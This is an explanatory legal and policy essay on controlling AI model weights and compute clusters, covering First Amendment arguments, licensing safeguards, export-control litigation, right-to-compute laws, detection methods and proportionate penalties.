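Challengers in US courts usually argue either that the Constitution protects what a control forbids or that Congress never gave the agency the power to impose it. The second argument is the more immediate threat to recent controls, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which does not mention remote access to chips or models.

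### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment limits laws that restrict speech, and courts have applied it to some computer code since the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code, the version that programmers write and read, of an encryption program he had written called Snuffle. Export rules required permission from the State Department, which refused it. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him because cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The *Bernstein* opinion is influential but not binding, because the court withdrew it so that more judges could rehear the case, and the dispute ended before they ruled.

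Two other appeals courts reached similar conclusions in decisions that still stand. *Junger v. Daley* (2000) held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) applied the Amendment to a program that unlocked DVDs, but upheld an order against distributing it because the order targeted what the program did.

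Supporters of open models extend these cases to weights. The Center for Democracy and Technology told the Commerce Department in CDT (2024) that the department might need to tailor controls on open models to the First Amendment. In June 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which represented Bernstein, made a similar argument about export controls on language models. An article in Lawfare goes further and argues that the models themselves have a claim to be "pure speech" because of how developers make them and what they are made of. A restriction would then face strict scrutiny, a test that few laws pass and that requires the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule.

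Rozenshtein (2024) takes the opposing view in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, arguing that weights are instructions to a machine. A programmer can read source code and see what it does, but even a specialist learns nothing from reading billions of weights. Rozenshtein borrows an argument from the law professor Orin Kerr, who objected to *Junger* because everything conveys information about itself. A padlock, for example, isn't speech, even though handing someone one may be the best way to explain how it works.

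Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights but probably does protect the training algorithms that people write and discuss. They compare weights to a program's machine-readable object code and say that *Bernstein* denied protection to object code. That overstates the ruling, since the panel expressly left open whether object code is protected.

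Few people read weights, but interpretability researchers study them to work out how a model reaches its answers, though they must use software to do so. A developer who publishes weights for that research has a better claim to be communicating than one who publishes them so that customers can run the model.

That difference could decide a case under the most recent appellate ruling, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). Defense Distributed publishes files for 3D-printing guns, and New Jersey had made it a crime to give such files to unlicensed people in the state. Judge Krause wrote for the Third Circuit that the First Amendment does not cover "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". The court set out five factors for deciding which code is covered, according to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026). Defense Distributed lost because its complaint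 did not give enough detail for the court to decide whether its code was covered. It had declined the trial judge's offer to let it add that detail.

The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August the company asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that appeals courts disagree about when the First Amendment covers code. For now, anyone challenging controls on model weights under the First Amendment in the Third Circuit would have to explain who learns what from the weights.

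The people who use a model may have rights of their own. Rozenshtein points out that the government could not ban a video game merely because nobody reads its object code. He thinks most users can exercise such a right through a hosted model, without having the weights. But a hospital can't use a hosted model to process patient records if privacy rules stop it from sending them to the host. Salib would give a model's outputs only the weaker protection that applies to tools for speaking and listening, such as loudspeakers.

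If a court applied the First Amendment to weights, it would probably follow *Corley*. The government would need an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and could restrict no more speech than necessary. Drafters can stay within this test by defining covered models by what they can do, such as break into a network, and never by the opinions they express. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* warns that, without such limits, an administration could use its powers against a company it considers "too woke".

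### Publishing weights and keeping them

Bernstein and Defense Distributed both wanted to distribute their files. If weights are speech, a law that requires permission to publish them is a prior restraint, which American courts distrust even more than punishment after publication. A rule on possession looks less like a restriction on speech, because someone who only keeps a file isn't communicating with anyone.

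However, if weights did count as speech, a ban on keeping them at home could be harder to defend than a ban on distributing them. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a man for keeping obscene films at home, although states could punish people for selling them. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it allowed a state to ban possession of sexual images of children because the state was trying to protect the victims and destroy the market. A ban on possessing dangerous weights would also aim to protect third parties, which brings it closer to *Osborne*. But unlike those images, which all record abuse, most copies of an open model harm nobody.

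The person with the leaked copy might cite *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), in which the Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded telephone call about a public dispute, because he had taken no part in the recording. A journalist who reports what a leaked model reveals about its developer could rely on that decision. It would probably be less help to someone who keeps the file to run it, because that person is not telling the public anything.

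A drafter should put publication and possession in separate clauses, so that a court can strike down one and leave the other in force.

### Speech safeguards in a licence

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks any licensing regime for them should include First Amendment protections. Legislators could then act before the courts settle the question, and the regime would be more likely to survive either ruling.

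The main precedent for such protections is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which a cinema owner had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court struck down the scheme because the censors could delay a film for a long time and the exhibitor had to go to court to challenge them. The Court required censors to approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed period, and to prove that the film was unprotected. It also required a prompt judicial decision. Other cases require narrow licensing criteria, so that an official can't refuse a licence out of dislike for the message. Mark and Scher recommend much the same safeguards for AI licences.

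A regulator that licenses the publication of weights could meet them as follows. The numbers are only suggestions.

| Safeguard | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Narrow criteria | The agency publishes its tests and the failing score, for example completing a specified network intrusion in more than half of attempts |
| Deadline | The agency decides within 45 days of receiving the weights and the developer's own test results |
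| Burden on the government | The developer hands over its evidence, but the agency must prove the danger |
| Court review | The agency must ask a court to confirm any refusal, and the court rules within 30 days |

The law can treat a film censor's missed deadline as permission, but doing the same for model weights is riskier because their release is irreversible. A safer rule would give the agency another 14 days to seek a court order and let the developer publish if it doesn't. *Freedman* allows a brief restraint to preserve the status quo while a court considers the case, though a judge might object to giving the agency more time after it missed its deadline. The agency also needs testers and computing power ready in advance.

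A licensing requirement for model weights should not cover research papers or training code. Mark and Scher think an order classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, which the government can justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Scher favours strict controls and works at the institute that drafted the superintelligence treaty, which makes this concession somewhat more credible.

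### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

An agency also needs a statute that authorises what it does. Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company, challenged the June 2026 directive to Anthropic mainly on this ground. It had built its platform on Fable 5, employed developers in Canada, and lost access to the model when Anthropic shut it down for everyone. The company filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in federal court in Washington, DC, on 23 June, asking the judge to vacate the directive, according to The Next Web (2026).

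Legion LegalTech's complaint accuses the US government of exceeding its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion also argues no existing export classification covers cloud access to a model.

Legion faces difficulty because Congress exempted export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A challenger must usually show that BIS plainly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that its decision was unreasonable.

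Opinions on the merits differ. Rozenshtein's article on the directive calls the legal authority plausible. According to the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly have relied on an exception for software that is already widely disseminated. The government would answer that Anthropic gave the public only the use of the software, not the software itself, but that answer undermines the government's own theory that giving someone the use of the model exports it.

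No ruling on Legion's claims had been reported by November 2026. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls a week after the company sued, and federal courts decide only live disputes, so the government can argue that the case is moot. Legion can reply that the government should not be able to end a lawsuit by stopping conduct it remains free to resume. The Cato Institute reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force, has said the government will probably use export controls again against a company that does not "cooperate". Legion would still have to show that it was itself likely to be harmed again.

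An emergency order can therefore cause harm and expire before any judge reviews it. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and access to the courts whenever the government restricts a model. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that the Commerce Department publish its criteria and that Congress then enact them. A statute could also make each order expire after a fixed period, for example 14 days, unless a court extends it, so that the government has to defend the order while it is still in force.

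### The Remote Access Security Act and BIS's answer

The Remote Access Security Act would amend the 2018 statute to let BIS regulate remote access to items that export rules already cover. The House of Representatives has passed the bill, but it had not become law when BIS issued its remote-access rule in November 2026. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the congressional term ends in January 2027.

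Critics cite the bill as evidence that BIS lacks the power now. Mayer Brown reads it as legislators' judgment that controlling remote access requires new authority. WilmerHale adds that BIS had pressed for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law. A pending bill is weak evidence by itself, since legislators may only want to confirm a power that an agency already has. BIS's lobbying is stronger evidence, especially since the agency had advised cloud companies for 17 years that they were not exporting anything.

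Courts have also become less willing to accept agencies' broad readings of their own powers. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide what a statute means without deferring to the agency. Under the major questions doctrine, they look for clear authorisation from Congress before accepting that an agency has a power of great economic and political significance. Mark and Scher conclude that a licensing system for AI models would need new legislation.

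In the November rule, BIS treats a change in the chips' end use as a transfer, so that it regulates the chips instead of the rental service. This argument is better than the one behind the June directive because the chips did leave the United States, and American law has long restricted what foreign buyers may do with controlled goods. The Malaysian data centre's operator can reply that it rented out computing power before and after its Chinese-owned tenant arrived, so its own use of the chips never changed. WilmerHale think it unclear whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule.

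BIS's answer also applies only to hardware abroad. Someone in Toronto who sends a prompt to a model in Virginia does not change the end use of any exported chip. Even the Remote Access Security Act might not settle that case, because it would cover remote access only to items already subject to export rules. Lawyers disagree about whether a hosted model qualifies. Mayer Brown notes that the regulatory definition of technology includes the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and did not originally refer to AI. A legislature that wants to control access to hosted models should name them in the statute.

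### Right-to-compute laws

Montana's Right to Compute Act, which the governor signed in April 2025, was the first law to protect the possession of computing power. It requires any government restriction on people's ability to own or use computational resources for lawful purposes to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The Act's definition of these resources includes software and machine learning, so it probably protects weights as well as chips. Legislators in other states, including New Hampshire and Ohio, have proposed similar measures.

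Montana's Act binds the state's own agencies, counties and cities. It can't limit federal export law, and a later Montana legislature can amend it or make an exception.

A register of large clusters would probably pass the test. The test might not even apply, because reporting a cluster does not stop anyone from owning or using it, although a penalty that shut down unregistered clusters would. If Montana required operators of clusters above 12 million TPP to report their location, capacity and an emergency contact, the state could argue that it can't respond to an attack from a cluster it doesn't know about, and that no lighter measure would give it the information. A threshold of 16 H100s would be hard to justify if the aim was to find frontier training.

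A ban on large clusters would probably fail. In the earlier example, 5 of 500 clusters above 12 million TPP were running prohibited training, so a ban would close 495 lawful clusters, possibly including the university's 1,000 chips, to stop 5. A narrower law would prohibit the training and let the state inspect clusters that their owners failed to register. The state would struggle to show that a ban on open weights is "necessary", since anyone willing to break the law could still download the file. A ban on leaked weights has a better chance because it affects few people, and the state can argue that keeping stolen property is not a lawful purpose.

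In a state with such a law, a drafter should begin with a register and regulate particular uses before regulating possession. The bill should also include the evidence for its threshold, because a court will ask why a higher threshold would not have been enough.

### Vague terms

A criminal law violates due process if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it leaves the police to decide what it forbids. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required people who loitered or wandered on the streets to show "credible and reliable" identification when an officer asked, because the law didn't specify what would satisfy the officer. An offence of possessing a "dangerous frontier model" would have the same fault.

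Defense Distributed also argued that New Jersey's law was vague. The trial judge found that the law gave fair notice of which files it covered and which uses it prohibited, and the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case.

A law on weights can be equally specific if it lists models by name. A law on clusters can give a figure in TPP and a method of calculating it. The November rule is less precise about its 90-day deadline, which depends on whether a data centre already supplies "significant" computing power. WilmerHale point out that BIS never defines the word, although it seems to have the 12 million TPP threshold in mind.

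### Compensation for property made unlawful

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use, but the government usually owes nothing when it bans a harmful use of property. Peter Mugler's brewery in Kansas was built when brewing was legal, and its value fell from $10,000 to about $2,500 after the state prohibited alcohol. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court held that the state did not have to compensate him, because it had prohibited an activity it considered harmful and had not taken the building for itself.

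Suppose a new law bans private clusters above 12 million TPP and the university's 1,000 chips are worth $25,000 each. If the university can sell 243 of them, it recovers about $6 million and keeps 757, just below the limit. If the government seizes the chips for a public cluster, it will normally have to pay for them. An order to destroy them falls between these cases and is more likely to lead to a lawsuit. A drafter can avoid most claims by giving owners time to sell the chips or move them to a licensed site.

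Weights are less likely to lead to large claims because an open model is free to download. But the hospital may have spent heavily on adapting its model and building software around it, and a grace period would let it move some of that work to a permitted model.

Mark and Scher advise legislators to state what a developer is entitled to under a licensing scheme and when that entitlement begins, because due process generally requires notice and a hearing before the government takes an entitlement away. A possession licence should also state what its holder is entitled to and from when. It should allow revocation before a hearing only in an emergency, with a prompt hearing afterward.

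### Property and expression in Europe

Article 1 of Protocol No. 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights protects possessions, but lets states control the use of property in the general interest if they strike a fair balance with the owner's rights. After the United Kingdom banned most handguns in 1997, a gun dealer complained about its lost business in *Ian Edgar (Liverpool) Ltd v United Kingdom* (2000). The European Court of Human Rights rejected the complaint. The government had offered compensation for surrendered guns, and the court did not accept that the government also had to pay for the dealer's lost future income. A ban on chips would be easier to defend if the government offered owners similar compensation or gave them enough time to sell.

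Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information. A restriction must have a clear basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim such as public safety or preventing crime, and be necessary in a democratic society, which includes being proportionate. The European Court of Human Rights has not decided whether model weights are information under Article 10. A European drafter can assume that Article 10 applies to publishing weights, limit the restriction to models that have failed a published test, and give the developer a right of appeal.

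## Finding and punishing unlawful possession

Investigators can usually find a cluster of 100,000 chips. They have a fair chance of finding one with 1,000 if they have sales records or an informant, but they may never find a copy of a model on a private disk. These odds also affect penalties, because lawmakers need harsher sentences to deter people who are unlikely to be caught.

### Finding a cluster

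The table is a rough guide to what each method can find and what it costs owners who obey the law.

| Method | Smallest cluster it is likely to reveal | Cost to lawful owners |
|---|---|---|
| Power records | Several thousand H100s | Occasional questions |
| Satellite images | Tens of thousands of H100s at a purpose-built site | None |
| Sales records | Any size, if the chips are new and the seller is honest | Identity checks when they buy |
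| Chip register | Any size, as a gap between sales and declarations | A report for each purchase, transfer and disposal |
| Location checks | A single chip, if it supports them | Extra software and some loss of privacy |
| Inspections | Any size, once inspectors have an address | Staff time and some risk to trade secrets |
| Whistleblowers | Any size, if several people know about it | Occasional false reports |

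Rahman thinks developers cannot hide a frontier-scale data centre from power-grid monitoring and satellite imagery. Analysts can estimate a site's power use by counting its cooling units in satellite images. But a cluster near the November 2026 threshold uses no more power than many cold stores and small factories, and its building would look ordinary in a satellite image.

Officials can narrow the search for undeclared chips by comparing sales records with owners' declarations. If a manufacturer has sold 50,000 chips into a country and owners there have declared 46,000, the other 4,000 may be broken, in storage, resold or smuggled. A register that records every transfer and disposal lets officials rule out most of the innocent explanations. The register must also cover chips that people bought before it began, or the totals will not match.

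In a location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into the hardware and returns it, while the server times the exchange. Light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second and no signal is faster, so a chip that replies within four thousandths of a second is at most 600 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could confirm that a chip was in southern Malaysia and not in China. A slow reply proves much less, because a poor connection also causes delays.

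Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a random sample. Suppose the Malaysian data centre has secretly sold 200 of its 20,000 chips. If inspectors look for the serial numbers of 300 chips chosen at random, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If only 20 chips are gone, the chance falls to 26 per cent. Surprise matters most for small clusters, since an owner can move a few servers overnight. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors visit any facility at short notice, with no right of refusal, but no country has yet used this power, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026).

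Employees may know about a cluster that appears in no records. Suppose that each person who knows about an unlawful cluster has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is 18 per cent if 20 people know and over 99 per cent if 500 know.

Rewards can encourage reporting. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, offers whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and Scher reports that it has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. In 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would offer the same percentages for reports of illegal chip exports. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the bill would also forbid employers to retaliate and require an investigation within 60 days of a credible report.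 It still needed the House's approval.

Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster with less computing power than eight H100s. He cites a finding that developers needed no more computing power than that for about half of the new techniques used in two major models, so a control on clusters can't stop small-scale research.

### Smuggled chips and the Chip Security Act

Recent prosecutions suggest that smugglers can move large numbers of chips through ordinary-looking companies. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million in Nvidia chips with false shipping papers. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that in March 2026 the department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth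 of AI chips to China. A November 2025 case concerned chips that allegedly went through Thailand and Malaysia.

The office of Senator Mike Rounds, who introduced the whistleblower bill, cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. At $25,000 per H100, $100 million buys 4,000 chips, about five times the November threshold.

Nobody knows how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that the number for 2024 was between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in three months. Both figures are based on incomplete evidence, and the width of the first range reflects how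 little can be learned from sellers' records about where chips go after the first sale.

Even a well-documented sale can lead to unlawful possession. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, was a major Nvidia customer when it was accused of helping to provide restricted chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and says some of the chips may have gone to China. The allegations remain unproven.

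Congress may soon require a way to check where exported chips are. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chips as the options. The bill would also require manufacturers to report credible information about diversion.

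Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed by early December 2026 to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. The measure was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

The chip industry's trade association had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia had told him privately that it could meet them. Nvidia then announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install software that can track the location of its processors. The announcement makes it hard to maintain that tracking is infeasible for those customers, but it doesn't show how well the software resists tampering.

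In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the version a House committee passed in March gives Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement and accepts "periodic" on-site audits, which could let owners prepare for each visit. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the second criticism is sound as a matter of inspection practice. Commerce could respond by auditing on random dates, which the word "periodic" does not clearly rule out.

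Even a perfect location check would not detect the main breach the November rule is meant to prevent. If the Malaysian data centre rents too many chips to its Chinese-owned tenant, every chip will still be in Malaysia.

### Training on many small sites

A developer may also try to avoid detection by splitting a training run across sites too small to register, the strategy that Rahman simulated in his May 2026 study. His simulator starts with the total operations that the hardware performs, C_throughput, and makes two adjustments:

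C_local = C_throughput × η

C_quality = C_local × χ

The factor η accounts for the losses when sites work separately and exchange compressed results. The factor χ accounts for a further loss when each site's limited memory forces the developer to train a model that is too small for the amount of computation. In the largest case, η is 0.39 and χ is 0.21. The hardware would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, which η reduces to the equivalent of 10²⁶ in a single data centre and χ then reduces to the 2.1 × 10²⁵ mentioned earlier.

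Rahman based the main efficiency factors on experiments with models of at most 16 billion weights and at most 16 copies training in parallel, so his estimates for thousands of sites extrapolate far beyond those experiments. A later public run with 72 billion weights went somewhat better than the simulator had predicted.

The length of the run affects the risk of discovery. A very long run makes little sense when technology and budgets are growing quickly, because a rival can start later with better equipment and finish first. Rahman uses a formula for the longest run worth attempting:

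T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and investment. At present rates, T is about four and a half months. Under the draft superintelligence treaty, which would slow all three, T would rise to about two years. A strict treaty would therefore make long secret runs more worthwhile, but it would also give investigators more time to find them. If investigators had a 5 per cent chance of finding a run each month, they would find 26 per cent of six-month runs and 71 per cent of two-year runs.

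Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work and how much they would burden everyone else:

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory threshold for registration | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
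| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

These ratings are Rahman's judgements and do not come from the simulator. The register may deserve a lower rating for the next few years, since he says that the strongest location checks don't exist on current hardware and that many chips already in use can't be upgraded. Whistleblower programmes can start at once, and they work better against larger operations, because a developer with hundreds of sites needs many people to buy, install and repair the machines. Rahman would add financial investigations, since spending hundreds of millions of dollars on chips leaves a trail even when each purchase is small.

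### Finding copies of weights

Few of these methods help find a weights file, because it leaves no sales record and may need only a couple of chips to run, far too few for investigators to expect to find. The police are most likely to find an unlawful copy when they search a computer for another reason, such as an extortion case.

Hosting platforms can find copies that people share publicly. A platform can check each upload against a list of hashes of prohibited files, and it can catch many altered copies by comparing the weights themselves, because light fine-tuning leaves most weights almost unchanged. Removing a model is harder when many people have lawfully posted copies. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Alibaba's Qwen models are the basis of roughly 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face. If a law banned Qwen, the platform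 would have to remove a large part of its catalogue, most of it presumably posted by people with ordinary purposes. A leaked closed model would be much easier to remove, because no upload of it could be legitimate. Peer-to-peer networks, where users send files directly to one another, have no central operator that a government could order to remove copies.

A developer can help trace a stolen or leaked model by making tiny, unique changes to selected weights in each authorised holder's copy. These changes can identify whose copy got out without affecting the model's answers. Further training or compression may make them harder to detect, and they don't show whether the holder leaked the file or was robbed.

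The developer can also test a suspicious online service by sending it prompts that the developer's model answers in an unusual way. If an unrelated model had an independent one in ten chance of giving each of those answers, it would match on all five of five prompts by accident once in 100,000 tries. A different model trained on the original's answers could also match, so matches are enough to justify an investigation but not a conviction.

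Once a model runs on a commercial service, the host can check accounts and filter requests. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined 20 ways of governing models in use and found that the technology needed for 15 of them is already in commercial operation. Controls the platform applies from outside can survive fine-tuning, unlike controls built into the model. None of the 20 was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself.

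### What a ban can do after publication

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, meaning places that many users have to go through. Published weights have no chokepoint, because anyone with a copy can pass it on. Chips and commercial hosting are still chokepoints, at least for large models. Few people own enough chips to run Kimi K3, so most who want to use it will need a host or rented chips.

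An export control on the published file would also face a legal obstacle. The diffusion rule's weights control left out published models, and WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) notes that whether an open-weight model counted as published would depend on its licence terms. A drafter who wants to cover such models has to include them explicitly and explain what the control can still achieve.

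A ban on commercial hosting is the most practical option. Hosts advertise, take payments and have an address, so a regulator can find them easily. The ban would cut off people without their own hardware, though they could turn to hosts abroad. It would not affect the hospital's local copy. According to Lawfare, some proposals would make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions are "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Many of them have a commercial interest in the outcome, but they would also have to identify every derived model.

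Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. A hosting law could similarly let hosts keep the model but require them to filter dangerous requests.

A government can also refuse to buy products that contain a particular model. It does not need search powers to enforce this, because it can require contractors to certify what their products contain and sue any that lie. Such a rule protects government systems but does little about misuse elsewhere.

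Finally, a court can add to the sentence of someone who used a covered model to commit a serious crime. In such cases the police already have a suspect and a reason to search the computer, and this places no burden on lawful holders. The law should require that the model made a real difference to the crime. Otherwise an extortionist who used it only to correct the spelling in a ransom note would get the same addition as one who used it to break into the network.

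### Penalties and the order of response

American export law already has severe penalties. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a civil fine can reach $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. BIS can also bar a company from dealing in American goods. A wilful violation can bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

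Economists since Gary Becker, who set out the theory in 1968, have compared the gain from an offence with the expected penalty. If *g* is the gain, *p* the probability of being caught and *F* the penalty, a person who cares only about money will obey when:

p × F > g

Rearranging gives:

F > g / p

Suppose the Malaysian data centre rents 800 H100s to its Chinese-owned tenant without a licence, at $2 per chip per hour. The rent comes to about $14 million a year, and a fifth of it, $2.8 million, is profit. The fine needed to deter the operator rises quickly as detection becomes less likely:

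| Probability of being caught | Fine needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | $5.6 million |
| 10% | $28 million |
| 1% | $280 million |

If the year's rent counts as the value of the transaction, the maximum civil fine is $28 million, which is enough to deter the operator only if the chance of being caught is at least one in ten. Supplier checks and whistleblowers could plausibly make the chance that high for a large data centre.

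For privately held weights, the probability may be far below 1 per cent. No individual could pay the fine the formula requires, so a legislature that follows it will use long prison sentences instead.

Those sentences would fall mainly on harmless people, because they are easier to find. In the earlier example, a ban left 500 harmless and 8 harmful holders. The harmless ones include hospitals and companies that keep inventories, answer auditors' questions and make no effort to hide. If investigators find 200 of them and one harmful holder, 200 of the 201 holders facing the harsh penalty will have meant no harm. The other seven harmful holders, whom the legislature had in mind when it set the penalty, will not have been found.

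Very long prison sentences also work less well than the formula implies. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the likelihood of being caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. If possessing a leaked model carries the same sentence as attacking a hospital with it, someone who already has the file risks little more by carrying out the attack.

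Most organisations will obey without such threats. Scher guesses that criminalising frontier AI research would cut the effort spent on it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, partly because investors would withdraw. He calls the figure speculative, and it assumes that people find the threat of enforcement credible. It would be too optimistic for possession of weights, because someone who already has the file doesn't need investors.

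It is therefore better to spend money on detection and keep penalties in proportion to what the holder knew and did. A **warning**, with 30 days to comply, is enough for an owner who failed to register but was not hiding anything. If the owner ignores it, the regulator can suspend or withdraw the **licence**, a powerful sanction for a data centre that needs more chips. A **civil fine** should at least remove the profit from a deliberate breach, but be much lower for a company that reports itself.

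**Seizure** makes sense when the holder might use or move the weights or chips before a hearing. If weights are seized, the court should also order the holder to identify and delete any other copies. **Prison** should be for people who knowingly smuggle chips, conceal a prohibited cluster, or keep or pass on leaked weights. Officials should be able to skip the earlier steps in dangerous cases, since warning a smuggler, for example, would mainly give them time to move the chips.

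Whistleblower rewards that are a share of the fine need adjusting for model weights. A share of a $28 million fine is worth millions, but a court may be unable to collect anything from someone with a leaked file. A fixed payment would give that person's friends or colleagues more reason to report them.

### What would happen to the four holders

A software supplier, an auditor or the hospital's own IT staff would probably notice a missed deadline for registering the model before any regulator did. The 16 GPUs use too little power to attract attention. The hospital should get a warning and time to register, or time to replace the model if the law bans it. A fine would be reasonable only if managers knew about the duty and ignored it, and seizing the machines could interrupt care.

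Officials would find the university's failure to register 1,000 H100s by comparing the seller's records with the register. A prohibited training run would be harder to spot, though the people who manage the cluster could find it in their logs. A warning followed by an inspection should be enough for a missed registration. If one researcher secretly ran the prohibited training, the state should prosecute that person, and the university should keep its chips if it reported the run and improved its checks.

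Billing staff at the Malaysian data centre could notice an unlicensed increase in the Chinese-owned tenant's share, and the chip supplier could notice it at the next order. American officials would need Malaysia's cooperation to inspect the site, but they could block further shipments without it. An operator that miscounted should have to reduce the tenant's share or apply for a licence. An operator that falsified its customer records should pay a fine larger than its profit and lose access to new chips, and the managers responsible could face prosecution.

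The person with the leaked copy would probably escape notice unless he shared the file, uploaded it to a host that recognised it, told someone, or became a suspect in another crime. If he deletes or reports it within the 14 days, nothing further should happen. If he knowingly keeps it longer, the police should seize the devices that hold it and a court should impose a modest sentence, even if he was only curious. Passing the file on deserves a much heavier sentence, because each new holder can pass it on again and the police are unlikely to find them all.
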